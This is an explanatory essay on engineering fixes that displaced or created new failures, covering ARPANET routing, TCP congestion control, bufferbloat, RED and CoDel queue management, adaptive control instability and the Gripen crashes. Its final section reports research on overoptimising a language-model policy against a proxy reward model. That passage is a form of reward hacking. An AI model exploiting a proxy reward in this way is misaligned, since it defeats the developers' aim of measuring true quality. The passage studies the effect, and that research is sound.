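3. After the next ten seconds, the announced costs are 1 for A and 5 for B.
4. All the traffic moves back to A, and the cycle continues until the load subsides.

An even split would load each link to 40% of its capacity and give a delay of 1.67, a third of the delay the packets experience. If the traffic grew to 120% of one link's capacity, the two links together could still carry it comfortably, but the link carrying all of it would overflow while the other carried nothing.

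Three features of the 1979 scheme combined to produce these swings. First, costs ranged very widely. A busy link could have 20 times the cost of an idle one of the same speed, and a busy slow link could have 127 times the cost of an idle fast one, so in principle routers might prefer a path of 127 links to a single slow one. Second, nothing limited how much a cost could change between announcements. Third, all routers reacted at once. The swings also triggered more announcements and recomputation, which used up link and processor capacity when the network had the least to spare.

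### A cost that no longer measured delay

In July 1987 engineers changed the cost calculation again and left the rest of the system alone. The new software converted the measured delay into an estimate of how full the link was, averaged that equally with the previous running average, and turned the result into a cost between fixed limits. For an ordinary 56-kilobit-per-second land line, the cost stayed at 30 units until the link was half full and then rose to at most 90. A busy link could therefore never cost more than three idle ones, and no packet would detour by more than two extra links, or "hops", to avoid it. The cost could change by only a little more than half a hop between announcements, and routers did not announce changes much smaller than that.

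To compare the two costs, Khanna and Zinky modelled an average link, using the ARPANET's map and peak-hour traffic from July 1987. If the traffic would fill 75% of the link, the delay-based cost is 4 hops, and over 90% of the traffic leaves. The revised cost is 2 hops, and under 30% leaves. These figures are calculated, not measured, but they explain the oscillation well. Under the delay-based cost, the link loses so much traffic that it looks almost idle at the next announcement, so nearly all of the traffic returns. Under the revised cost, most of the traffic stays, so a rush back to the link is unlikely.

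Bounding the cost works because some routes have better alternatives than others. Suppose the 80% load in the earlier example comes from four equal flows on A, and switching to B would add 0, 1, 2 and 3 hops to their paths.

| Period | Delay-based cost: load on A and B | Revised cost: load on A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80%, 0% | 80%, 0% |
| 2 | 0%, 80% | 60%, 20% |
| 3 | 80%, 0% | 60%, 20% |
| 4 | 0%, 80% | 60%, 20% |

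With the delay-based cost, A looks 4 hops worse than B. That justifies even the 3-hop detour, so all four flows move to B and then all return. The revised cost of A at 80% utilization would be 2.2 hops, but the limit on changes holds the first announced cost to about 1.5. A then looks half a hop worse than B, so the only flow that moves is the one that loses nothing by switching. This leaves A at 60% utilization, where its cost is 1.4 hops, too close to the last announced cost to justify a new announcement. Without the limit on changes, a second flow would have left and come back before the traffic settled.

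The example leaves out the averaging. Averaging alone does not stop oscillations, but it slows them, which reduces the number of announcements. In control engineering terms, the revision lowered the system's gain, which is how strongly it reacts to a given reading.

As a measure of delay, the new cost was worse than the old one. It was the same for an idle link and a half-full one. At high load it treated a satellite link like a land line of the same speed, although signals take much longer to reach a satellite and return. Khanna and Zinky acknowledge that packets would no longer always take the quickest path when traffic was light. The old cost had offered that guarantee only in light traffic anyway, and delays in the busy hours fell a great deal:

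| Peak hours | May 1987 | August 1987 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (kilobits per second) | 366 | 414 | +13% |
| Round-trip delay (milliseconds) | 635 | 339 | −47% |
| Routing updates per link per second | 2.04 | 1.74 | −15% |
| Hops taken per message | 4.91 | 3.70 | −25% |
| Hops on the shortest possible path | 3.97 | 3.24 | −18% |

The last row complicates the comparison because messages in August were travelling between places that were closer together on the network, which would have shortened delays under any routing scheme. If delay were proportional to the shortest possible path, this alone would have reduced it to about 519 milliseconds. Delay fell a further 35% below that, and Khanna and Zinky credit most of the improvement to the new routing metric.

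Changes in the computers attached to the network may also have helped. Jacobson (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, mentions presenting a gentler way of starting transmissions to internet engineers in February 1987, and any machines that had adopted it by August would have put less strain on the ARPANET. The record of dropped packets is stronger evidence than the table that the new software itself helped. Drops fell sharply just after it was installed, whereas a gradual change in thousands of computers should have produced a gradual decline. However, the estimate that the revision raised the network's effective capacity by 25% came from the people who designed it, at the contractor BBN.

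Khanna and Zinky list problems that the 1987 fix left unsolved, but they do not report a new failure caused by it. Changing a link's cost can move only whole routes, so if a few large flows make up most of the traffic, no choice of cost will spread them evenly. Routers would have to split a single flow over several paths to do that. The routers also continued to recompute their routes simultaneously, because staggering them would have meant redesigning how they forwarded packets.

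### Packet loss as a sign of congestion

Routers determine the path data takes, while the computers at either end control how much they send. In October 1986 the internet suffered the first of several "congestion collapses". The transfer rate between two sites in Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40.

Jacobson traced much of the problem to TCP, the protocol most computers used to send data over the internet. Under TCP, the receiver acknowledges the packets it gets, and the sender retransmits any packet whose acknowledgement is late. When the network was busy, acknowledgements arrived after the senders' timers expired, so the senders retransmitted packets that were only delayed, which made the network busier. In one trace Jacobson published, a connection used only 35% of the available bandwidth for useful data, and the computer sent some of the data five times.

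He and his colleague Mike Karels responded by improving the timers and making new connections increase their sending rate gradually. They also made the sender adjust its window, the number of packets it may have in transit at once. The window grows by one packet per round trip until a packet is lost, then halves.

This last rule uses packet loss as a proxy for congestion. Jacobson argued that transmission damages fewer than 1% of packets on most paths, so a missing packet was probably dropped at a full buffer. Every existing network also already lost packets when overloaded, whereas a rival proposal for a purpose-built signal would have required a new field in each packet and changes to every gateway.

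Like the 1979 routing fix, this was a large net gain. Baker and Fairhurst (2015), in *IETF Recommendations Regarding Active Queue Management*, mainly credit these changes with preventing congestion collapse on the modern internet, although they add that local collapses still occur. But a sender that waits for a loss gets no warning until a buffer has overflowed. The rule therefore depended on the size of the buffers, which network equipment makers chose separately.

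### Larger buffers

Packets tend to arrive in bursts, and small buffers dropped so many of them that links sat partly idle while senders recovered. Engineers therefore recommended buffers large enough to hold a full window, calculated as the link's speed multiplied by a typical round-trip time of 100 milliseconds. Memory then became cheap, and manufacturers installed far more than this. Some did so deliberately to avoid losing packets, but memory chips small enough for the job were also becoming impossible to buy.

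In *Controlling Queue Delay*, Nichols and Jacobson (2012) illustrate the effect of an oversized window with a path that holds 20 packets in transit and whose slowest link sends one packet every 10 milliseconds. A window of 20 packets keeps that link fully occupied. With a window of 25, the extra five packets wait in the buffer. Each time a packet leaves, its acknowledgement prompts the sender to send another, so the queue never clears. The queue delays every packet by 50 milliseconds without increasing throughput.

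This form of TCP keeps enlarging the window past 25 until a packet is lost. If the buffer holds 200 packets, the queue can grow until each packet waits two seconds. Engineers who installed large buffers to prevent losses also postponed the only signal that made senders slow down. The resulting queueing delay is called bufferbloat.

This is a displaced failure. Jacobson had described the weakness in a 1988 footnote, in which six surplus packets form a queue that cannot shrink, but small buffers had kept such queues short. Whether the larger buffers also caused net degradation depends on the user. A long download ran about as fast as before, but a telephone call or game on the same connection could become unusable.

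Dischinger and colleagues measured nearly 2,000 home connections in 2007 and found that queues for outgoing data often exceeded 600 milliseconds on telephone lines and generally exceeded a second on cable. In 2010 Kreibich and colleagues found that most cable equipment had a buffer of either 128 or 256 kilobytes. At an upload speed of one megabit per second, the smaller buffer takes about one second to empty and the larger about two. On one American cable connection, a large upload raised the round-trip time from under 10 milliseconds to more than 1.2 seconds.

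Engineers took years to recognise the cause, partly because the usual measurements looked healthy. Throughput was high, and most consumer speed tests were too short to fill the buffers. Tests that ran longer seldom timed packets while the link was full. One engineer investigating slow browsing at home kept losing track of the problem because he suspended his uploads before testing, which let the buffers drain. Internet providers usually blamed congestion, but as Nichols and Jacobson point out, the normal remedies for congestion, such as usage limits, have no effect on this kind of queue.

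### RED and the average queue

A router can make senders slow down earlier by dropping a few packets before its buffer is full, a technique called active queue management. *Random Early Detection Gateways for Congestion Avoidance* (Floyd and Jacobson, 1993) introduced the best-known early version, Random Early Detection (RED). A RED router keeps a running average of its queue length. Once the average passes a threshold, the router drops or marks each arriving packet with a probability that depends on the average. Choosing packets at random makes it less likely that all senders will slow down together and leave the link underused.

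RED could work well, but its threshold and other settings were hard to choose. In *whatever happened to RED?*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, Kristoff (2001) reported fewer packet drops in an experiment when RED was on. In *RED in a Different Light*, Jacobson, Nichols and Poduri (1999) conceded that the original paper gave little guidance on choosing the settings.

They also wrote that internet routers had used RED "widely and successfully". A year later, Floyd (2000) told network operators that as far as she knew there was "not much deployment", and asked them to report any difficulty or success. RED's inventors evidently had no reliable count of its use. Later evidence fits Floyd's impression better. An internet research group had recommended RED as the default in 1998, but in 2015 Baker and Fairhurst described its use as limited and withdrew the recommendation, because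 the right settings had proved hard to predict.

Meanwhile, other researchers had proposed successors to RED. According to Nichols and Jacobson, these added settings and complexity but still relied on queue length, even after Feng and colleagues argued in 2002 that it predicts congestion poorly. Nichols and Jacobson had reduced RED to a single setting in 1998, and found that almost any value worked for long transfers but almost none worked for bursty traffic.

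The problem with RED was its measure, average queue length. On the path that holds 20 packets, a sender might transmit its whole window of 20 in one burst every round trip. The queue then jumps to 20 and drains to nothing before the next burst. This queue is useful because it keeps the slow link busy. *Controlled Delay Active Queue Management* (Nichols, Jacobson and colleagues, 2018) points out that its average length is about half the burst, which is 10 packets. The harmful standing queue from a window of 25 has an average length of 5. RED's measure therefore rates the useful queue as twice as bad as the harmful one, and any threshold low enough to catch the harmful queue also penalizes the useful one.

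The right queue length also depends on the link's speed. Twenty full-sized packets clear in 2.4 milliseconds at 100 megabits per second, but take 240 milliseconds at one megabit per second. The speed of a wireless link can fall that far when someone carries a laptop into another room, so a setting that was right a minute ago may be wrong now.

### CoDel and the shortest wait

Nichols and Jacobson replaced the measure. Their method, CoDel (for "controlled delay"), tracks the shortest time that any recent packet waited in the buffer. In a burst that drains completely, at least one packet waits hardly at all, while in the standing queue of five packets, every packet waits about 50 milliseconds. The shortest wait therefore separates the two cases that the average puts in the wrong order. Because it is a time, it needs no adjustment when the link changes speed.

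If the shortest packet wait in the queue stays above 5 milliseconds for 100 milliseconds, CoDel drops a packet. If the queue persists, it keeps dropping packets, at intervals that shrink with the square root of the number of drops so far. It stops when the wait falls below 5 milliseconds.

The 100 milliseconds is roughly the longest round trip that most connections need, which gives senders time to react. The 5 milliseconds comes from a calculation. Let f be the permitted standing queue as a fraction of the round-trip time. For the version of TCP that Nichols and colleagues analyse, the ratio of throughput to delay is proportional to

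(1 + 2f − f²/3) / (1 + f)²

This ratio is 1 when f is 0 and falls as f grows, very slowly at first. It is 0.997 at f = 0.05, 0.989 at f = 0.1 and 0.667 at f = 1. Throughput rises with f, so a small standing queue barely lowers the ratio and keeps the link busier. They chose 5% over 10% to protect connections with shorter round trips, and 5% of 100 milliseconds is 5 milliseconds. RED's thresholds had no comparable derivation that would fit every link.

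In their 2012 simulations of a home connection, Nichols and Jacobson compared CoDel with tail drop, the traditional practice of dropping packets only when the buffer is full:

| Simulated link | Median delay, tail drop | Median delay, CoDel | Data delivered by CoDel, relative to tail drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 kbit/s, download | 73 ms | 18 ms | 95% |
| 512 kbit/s, upload | 37 ms | 9 ms | 92% |
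| 1.5 Mbit/s, download | 49 ms | 8 ms | 92% |
| 1.5 Mbit/s, upload | 0 ms | 0 ms | 103% |

Another simulation varied the speed of a wireless link between 1 and 100 megabits per second. With tail drop, packets waited up to 10 seconds. With CoDel, the median wait was 2.7 milliseconds, and almost the same amount of data was delivered. RED came in between and responded more slowly than CoDel to the changes in speed. Nichols and Jacobson also tried going back to small buffers that held only 10 packets, and throughput fell by about 75%. Undoing the earlier fix would therefore have brought back the problem that larger buffers were meant to solve.

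The inventors ran these simulations themselves and wrote that deployment would be the real test. They had already identified one obstacle to deployment. A queue forms wherever a fast link feeds a slow one, and in many homes this is inside a sealed cable modem. Running CoDel on the router next to it does not control the modem's queue. An owner can move the queue to the router by setting the router to send more slowly than the modem, but then loses any extra speed the provider sometimes offers.

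Other engineers worked on the sender's side. *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet*, a later history, credits TCP Vegas (1994) with starting a line of research on senders that treat rising delay as an early sign of congestion instead of waiting for packet loss. Google's BBR is part of this line.

CoDel has been part of the Linux kernel, which many home routers run, since 2012. But Nichols and colleagues published their 2018 specification as experimental, not as an internet standard, and they advise using CoDel with separate queues for different flows because managing a single queue leaves many problems unsolved. They add that none of the earlier methods had been widely deployed. CoDel's inclusion in the kernel does not show how many routers and modems have it switched on, and the 2015 recommendations and 2018 specification are too old to show how common it is in 2025 or 2026.

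### Engineering histories as evidence

Cases like these are good evidence of how such failures happen. Khanna and Zinky traced the ARPANET's failure from announced cost to chosen routes, then to traffic and back to cost, and showed by calculation which step made the loop unstable. The order of events is also fairly certain. Jacobson described the standing queue in 1988, well before measurements of home connections revealed delays of a second or more, so he did not devise the explanation to fit those measurements.

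These cases are much weaker evidence about how large an effect was, since the ARPANET had no duplicate network that kept the old routing metric for comparison. The record may also omit some of what changed. In *Global congestion collapse*, a message to an internet history mailing list, Mills (2004) admits that he secretly built priority queueing into the routers of NSFNET, another early American network. The routers put traffic from people typing commands to distant computers near the front of the queue and email at the back, and many of these users stopped complaining. Anyone who compared complaints before and after without knowing this would have credited some other change.

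These histories also cannot establish how often fixes backfire. Engineers write papers about a fix when it fails in an interesting way or when they have a better one to propose, and both sequences here come largely from people explaining why their own replacement was necessary. Suppose engineers make 1,000 fixes and 20 of them backfire. If they publish accounts of all 20 failures but only one in 50 successes, there will be about 20 accounts of each kind, and about half the published fixes will have backfired, although the true rate is 2%.

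The comparison with language models is also limited because developers cannot work out in advance how a policy trained on a reward model will react to a new measure. Engineers could do this for a router, which picks the path with the lowest total metric from a map, and for a TCP sender, which follows a few fixed rules.

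## Documented cases from control engineering

A feedback controller measures what a machine is doing, compares this with what the machine should be doing, and acts to reduce the difference. A thermostat controls a heater this way, and an autopilot controls an aircraft. Engineers call the controlled machine the plant. Most controllers have fixed settings, which a designer chooses using a mathematical model of the plant. An adaptive controller changes its own settings while it runs, which is useful when the designer doesn't know the plant well, or when the plant changes, as an aircraft's response does with speed and height. Adaptive controllers resemble trained policies more closely than routers do, because their behaviour depends on data, but engineers can often still calculate what the controllers will do.

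Those calculations have explained many failures. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) reviews several adaptive methods whose defects went unnoticed at first and usually showed up as unexpected instability. Anderson thinks practitioners are right to distrust the technology, but he also describes remedies.

### The MIT rule

One of these methods, the MIT rule, dates from the late 1950s. Suppose a designer knows how quickly a plant responds but not how strongly, and wants it to behave like a given reference model. The controller multiplies each command by an adjustable gain k before passing it to the plant. The error e is the plant's output minus the model's. The MIT rule changes k in the direction that reduces e² fastest, which is gradient descent on the squared error:

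dk/dt = −g × e × (model output)

Here g sets the speed of adaptation. The formula includes the model's output because, if k is constant over time, a slightly larger k changes the error in proportion to that output.

In practice k isn't constant, since the rule is changing it. The plant takes time to respond, so the error reflects slightly earlier values of k. This delay hardly matters if k changes much more slowly than the plant responds. If k changes about as fast as the plant responds, the rule keeps changing k after it has reached the right value, because the output still reflects earlier values. The output then overshoots, and the rule moves k back too far.

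For example, suppose the plant responds through two successive one-second lags, its true strength matches the model's, and the command is a constant r. The adaptation is stable only if every root of s(s + 1)² + gr² = 0 has a negative real part, which requires gr² to be below 2. With g = 1, k settles at the correct value when the command is 1, but when the command is 1.5, gr² is 2.25 and k oscillates with growing amplitude. Testing the controller only with the smaller command would not have revealed this instability.

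The squared error was a good measure of what the designer wanted here, and the failure came from acting on it too fast. Lowering g helps, for much the same reason that damping the ARPANET's metric did, but it slows adaptation. Dividing each adjustment by 1 plus the square of the model's output is a better fix for this example. The stability condition becomes gr²/(1 + r²) < 2, which holds for every constant command as long as g is at most 2.

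### Rohrs' counterexample

By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved that several newer adaptive algorithms were stable. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) objected that these proofs required the designer to know the plant's relative degree, which determines how its response falls off at very high frequencies. Models of real plants always leave out some fast behaviour, such as vibration, and every plant is subject to some disturbances.

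Rohrs and colleagues identified two ways for these algorithms to become unstable. In one, the command contains a sine wave at a frequency where the omitted behaviour delays the plant's response by half a cycle, so the controller's corrections reinforce the error. In the other, a persistent disturbance, which may be constant, keeps the error from reaching zero. The controller keeps changing its settings in response, as if they were the cause of the remaining error.

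The second mechanism is easy to reproduce. Suppose the designer models a plant as a single one-second lag when it really has three in series. To hold the output at 0, the controller applies −k times the measured output and raises k at a rate equal to the square of that measurement. Every positive k would be safe if the model were right, but the real plant becomes unstable once k exceeds 8.

Suppose the sensor reads 1 unit too high. The measured output is then about 1/(1 + k), which never reaches zero, so k never stops rising. In about four minutes, k rises from 0 to 8, while the measured error falls from 1 to 0.11 and the real error grows from 0 to 0.89. Anyone watching the measurement would see steady improvement until the plant began to oscillate. An offset half as large takes about 16 minutes to raise k to 8, and any offset, however small, eventually does the same.

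Rohrs and colleagues concluded that existing adaptive algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs". Anderson describes their counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms, and he treats it as one more failure that engineers can explain and avoid. His criticism of the broader claim is fair. In the three-lag example, a ceiling of 5 on k would prevent the instability, although the controller would still receive a false reading. The narrower claim, that the stability proofs did not cover realistic plants, was correct. It led researchers to develop modified algorithms that keep every signal within bounds despite small disturbances and omitted dynamics.

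### Bursting

Bounded signals can still be very large for short periods. Some adaptive controllers estimate a model of the plant and then calculate their settings from the estimates. Suppose the plant follows

dy/dt = −by + cu

where y is the output, u is the controller's action, and b and c are both 1. The designer wants a bandwidth of 3, meaning that any deviation from the command r should die away as e^(−3t). If the controller's estimates are B and C, it calculates

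u = −((3 − B)/C) × y + (3/C) × r

With correct estimates, this gives u = −2y + 3r, and deviations die away as intended.

Once the output has settled at a constant command, y and u both equal r, so the data show only that b and c are equal. Estimates of −0.5 for both fit these data as exactly as the true values do, but they give u = 7y − 6r. Substituting this into the real plant gives dy/dt = 6(y − r). This system has a pole at +6, so deviations grow as e^(6t), or about 400-fold every second.

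More generally, if both estimates equal p, the real pole is at −3/p. As p falls from 1 to 0.5, the pole moves from −3 to −6 and the controller corrects deviations faster than the designer specified. It becomes unstable only when p is negative.

Small disturbances can cause this drift because constant data do not correct it. When the controller becomes unstable, the output swings violently. The swings provide the varied data the estimator needed to tell b from c, so the estimates return to sensible values and the output settles. Then the drift starts again, in a cycle engineers call bursting. The estimator's fit to recent data does not predict these bursts, much as a reward model's accuracy on familiar answers is a poor guide to its scores for new ones.

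Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proves that a wide class of estimators can burst. These estimators find the right parameters when the data are varied and noise-free, limit how fast their estimates change, and keep the estimates within a set the designer allows. However low the disturbance, some sequence of signals produces recurring bursts of error about as large as the strongest signal multiplied by the distance from the true parameters to the farthest point in the allowed set.

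In the proof, a small disturbance can hide the difference between the real plant and a false one while the signals are weak, so the estimator settles on the false one. A strong signal then reveals the mistake. Tsakalis attributes bursting more to the error being minimised than to the method of minimising it. If he is right, a better method of minimising the same error would not prevent bursting.

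### What the remedies for bursting cost

A common remedy is a dead zone, which stops adaptation whenever the prediction error is too small to distinguish from noise. Tsakalis compared this with other approaches in a simulation designed to cause bursts. The simulation alternated between 85 time units with a weak command and a disturbance that opposed the plant's movements, and 15 time units with a command of 1 and no disturbance. The basic controller learned to push against the disturbance, which made the system unstable once the disturbance was gone, so the output burst each time the command rose.

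The dead zone reduced these bursts considerably, but the tracking error during the strong phases was close to 2, twice the size of the command. The dead zone had stopped the controller from learning from noise, and also from correcting real errors below the threshold. This is a displaced failure. Whether it is also a net degradation depends on the application, since brief large errors might destroy one machine while constant moderate errors would make another useless.

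Another estimator, which tracks the set of parameter values consistent with the data and uses its centre as the estimate, left a steady error of only about 0.2. Tsakalis also simulated a combination he had helped to develop, which keeps the basic adaptation rule but uses the set of consistent values to narrow the range of allowed estimates. After a first burst much like the basic controller's, the estimates could no longer drift far into the dangerous region. Later bursts were limited, and the error went to zero during the strong phases.

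The combined method avoided the dead zone's failure, but the designer must also know a limit on the disturbance at every instant. If the real disturbance exceeds that limit, the data can rule out every possible value, and the estimator must restart. The method also learns most from large errors. When Tsakalis began the simulation with a strong phase, no large burst occurred, so the estimator ruled out fewer values, and the later errors were smaller but more persistent.

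Its guarantees also apply only to plants that do not change, although changing plants are a major reason to use adaptive control. During a quiet period, a plant's true parameters can drift without affecting the data, so the estimator cannot follow them. Dead zones offer no guarantee against bursts in this case either. High-gain feedback, another remedy, can shrink the bursts but makes the system less robust to behaviour that the model leaves out. Adding a test signal keeps the data varied but permanently disturbs the plant.

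These fixes did make the remaining failures less severe. The unmodified algorithms could become completely unstable, the modified ones produced bounded bursts, and the dead zone replaced those bursts with a moderate steady error when the plant was constant. But in 1997, Tsakalis still considered bursting a major obstacle to reliable adaptive control.

### Redesigning a controller from its own data

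Engineers can avoid continuous adaptation by working in rounds. They run a controller, fit a model of the plant to the data, design a better controller from the model, and repeat. Developers who repeatedly retrain a reward model and its policy do something similar.

Anderson points out that a model identified from data is valid only for a restricted range of controllers. A gentle controller hardly excites a plant's fast behaviour, so data collected under it contain little information about that behaviour. A model may fit those data very well and still be wrong about how the plant behaves under an aggressive controller, which is usually what an engineer trying to improve performance wants next.

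This example uses the same plant with three one-second lags, but with an accurate sensor. When signals change slowly, the plant behaves much like a single three-second lag, so a model fitted under gentle control might represent it as one. In that model, raising the gain k always makes deviations die away faster. The table compares the model's predictions with the real plant's behavior. A rate of 0.5 means that deviations shrink as e^(−0.5t).

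| Gain k | Predicted rate of decay | Real rate of decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 3.67 | −0.08 (deviations grow) |

Raising the gain straight from 1 to 10 makes the plant unstable, although the model predicted a very fast response. If the engineer tries 2 first, deviations die away more slowly than before, although the model predicted they would die away faster. This mismatch shows that the model is missing something while the plant is still safe, and the engineer can use the new data to help correct the model. Small steps also keep the next controller close to the conditions in which the model was fitted, as the KL penalty does for a reward model.

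Small steps work here because the plant's real rate of decay falls gradually before it becomes negative, which provides a warning. If a system behaves normally up to its limit and then fails abruptly, a series of small, successful steps may reveal very little.

### Bode's sensitivity integral

In all these cases, a better design could at least reduce the failure. Some control problems have a limit that no redesign of the controller can remove. To state it, let |S(ω)| be the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω. The controller suppresses the disturbance where this factor is below 1 and amplifies it where the factor is above 1. Bode's sensitivity integral, as set out by Grauer, in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, says that

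∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = π × (sum of the real parts of the unstable poles)

The integral runs over frequencies from zero to infinity, and the poles are those of the plant and controller before the feedback loop is closed. If none is unstable, the right-hand side is zero. Amplification at some frequencies must then balance suppression at others, which engineers call the waterbed effect.

A controller that halves all disturbances between 0 and 10 radians per second contributes −6.9 to the integral, because the natural logarithm of one half is −0.69. If the balancing amplification is spread evenly over the next 10 radians per second, disturbances in that range double. If it is spread evenly over the next 40, they grow by 19%. If the controller instead cuts the low-frequency disturbances to a tenth of their original size, disturbances across those 40 radians per second grow by 78%.

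This may still be worthwhile. If most disturbances are slow, halving them and adding 19% to the few fast ones reduces the total error. The change becomes harmful when the amplified band contains strong disturbances, or when |S| becomes so large at some frequency that a small error in the model could make the system unstable.

An unstable plant makes the balance worse, because the right-hand side is then positive. Grauer discusses the X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings. The control engineer Gunter Stein approximated its |S| with straight lines and obtained a peak of

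M = exp((πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ)

where p is the unstable pole, Ω₁ the frequency up to which the aircraft must respond well, and Ωₐ the highest frequency at which its hardware can be controlled. With p = 6, Ω₁ = 3 and Ωₐ = 40 radians per second, M is 1.73. A stable aircraft with the same requirements would have an M of 1.08. The usual military safety margin against delays is guaranteed only if M is at most 1.31.

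According to Stein, the X-29's design teams argued for years over which of them was doing something wrong before they understood this. The aircraft eventually flew with relaxed requirements. Grauer disputes Stein's figure of 40 radians per second for Ωₐ and reports that the first structural vibrations, which Stein took as the main limit, began at about 70. With that value, the formula gives 1.37, so by this rough calculation the guarantee would still have been unattainable.

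The equation above applies to a single feedback loop that is linear, does not change over time, and has a response that falls off quickly enough at high frequencies (a relative degree above one). Researchers have extended it to some other systems. The limit matters in practice only if the hardware restricts control to a finite range of frequencies, because otherwise the amplification could be spread over so wide a range that it would be negligible at any one frequency. Engineers can also avoid a particular trade-off by changing the hardware, such as by moving an aircraft's centre of gravity to make the aircraft stable.

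Bode's integral limits a precisely defined quantity in one kind of system, so it doesn't show that fixing one failure must always cause another. No known law keeps the total of a reward model's errors constant, and better judgements can reduce some errors without increasing others.

### The Gripen crashes

The JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter, is unstable by design, like the X-29. A computer constantly moves its control surfaces to keep it steady, and the pilot's stick commands pass through the same computer. A prototype crashed in February 1989. In August 1993 the first production aircraft crashed during a display over central Stockholm with the same pilot on board. He ejected unhurt, but about 15 people reported injuries.

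*Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), the report on the second crash by Statens haverikommission, the Swedish accident investigation board, attributes both crashes to deficiencies in the control system. In 1993 the pilot was leaving a slow, steep turn and moved the stick fully to the right. The aircraft rolled faster than he expected, and he corrected sharply. These inputs made the control surfaces move at their maximum speed, and the surfaces fell behind the movements that the pilot and the computer commanded.

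The pilot therefore saw the effect of each correction late and corrected again. Engineers call this a pilot-induced oscillation. It resembles the MIT rule's instability, with a person in place of the adaptation rule. The computer also had to use the control surfaces to keep the unstable aircraft from pitching up, and they could not move fast enough to do this and follow the pilot's corrections. The aircraft was out of control about two and a half seconds after leaving the turn.

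Between the two crashes, the manufacturer Saab and the Swedish defence procurement agency clarified who was responsible for airworthiness and began regular exchanges with American specialists. The aircraft's handling during take-off and landing improved so much that these specialists called it excellent in 1993. Saab also thoroughly studied what happened when the control surfaces reached their maximum speed of movement during landing. In simulations, pilots struggled to keep control if the surfaces were at that limit for more than about 2% of the task.

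However, the board found that nobody had studied this limit in enough depth for the other permitted flight conditions. The second crash therefore seems to have come from an old weakness that the developers had only partly fixed. Nothing in the report suggests that the landing improvements caused the crash, so it does not count as a displaced failure. The report gives few details of how the first accident unfolded, so it is unclear how closely the two oscillations resembled each other.

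The developers had seen the weakness before the crash. During simulator tests of the control software, an engineer made the aircraft pitch up out of control with a few full movements of the stick. A test pilot reproduced this with more difficulty and judged the safety margin sufficient. The developers assumed that pilots would not fly that way and closed the report, marked "No action". A review group considered further analysis, but nobody filed the formal problem report that would have led to a change in the software.

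The simulator was a poor test of that assumption. When Saab compared landings in the simulator with real ones in similar turbulence, all three test pilots moved the stick less in the simulator:

| Test pilot | Stick activity in the simulator | Stick activity in flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14 |
| 2 | 7 | 24 |
| 3 | 2 | 11 |

The board attributes the difference to the simulator's simple picture, its lack of motion, and the absence of real stress. A control system that reached its limits only when pilots moved the stick hard would therefore have seemed safer in the simulator than it was.

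Saab had also fully validated one version of the software but ran only limited tests on the next three, which changed only numerical constants and included the one in use during the crash. The production aircraft was more than 10% lighter than the test aircraft, and its stick could move 9 degrees to each side instead of the 7 specified for validating the final version. The board could not determine the effect of each difference but believed that together they had contributed to the crash. It suggested that a large number of changes to constants might have unexpected effects and need fuller validation.

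An earlier fix had made one of the aircraft's safeguards less useful, though it did not cause the oscillation. The aircraft warned the pilot when its control surfaces had been moving at their maximum speed for too long. To reduce false alarms from certain sensors, engineers had delayed all warnings by about a second without examining how this would affect each one. In the crash, the warning reached the pilot only once he could no longer regain control. Without the delay, it would have come at about the time he began the hard backward pull that preceded the loss of control. That might still have been too late, and the board also doubted that a pilot would notice this kind of warning in a critical situation.

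The board compared Saab's approach with the one used for the French Rafale, another unstable fighter. French engineers recorded how pilots moved the controls in a simulator, then had a computer replay those movements across the permitted range of flight. Wherever the aircraft came close to a physical limit, they changed the software so that no stick command could take it there, accepting some loss of performance. After about 1,300 hours of flight, the French procurement agency told the board that the Rafale had no problem with pilot-induced oscillations.

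After the crash, a joint group from Saab and the Swedish agency proposed softening the aircraft's response, removing the warning delay and tightening validation. The board also recommended more flights that resembled operational use, because the simulator had not shown how pilots would really fly.

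## Experiments that test one fix to a reward model

### Overoptimisation against a gold reward model

Collecting human judgements at every stage of training costs too much, so researchers who study reward models also simulate the judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model that had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of the labels, optimised against each proxy, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

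They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the one with the highest proxy score becomes the output. Its KL divergence from the starting policy depends only on n. It equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold scores closely followed these curves:

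best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

A larger α makes quality rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner. The whole gain is lost when the divergence reaches four times its value at peak quality with best-of-n, or about 7.4 times with reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

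Larger proxies had a lower β, so quality peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. The KL penalty did not help, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

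The reinforcement-learning curve can also be used to predict the effect of repeated fixes. Suppose developers split a training run into k equal parts and train a new reward model on fresh judgements before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances covered in the parts add up to d, the final gold score rises by βd log k, which is 0.69βd for two parts and 1.39βd for four. This assumes that each new reward model is as reliable in the policy's new region as the first one was near the start. The formula must also fail for large k, because otherwise the gain would have no limit.

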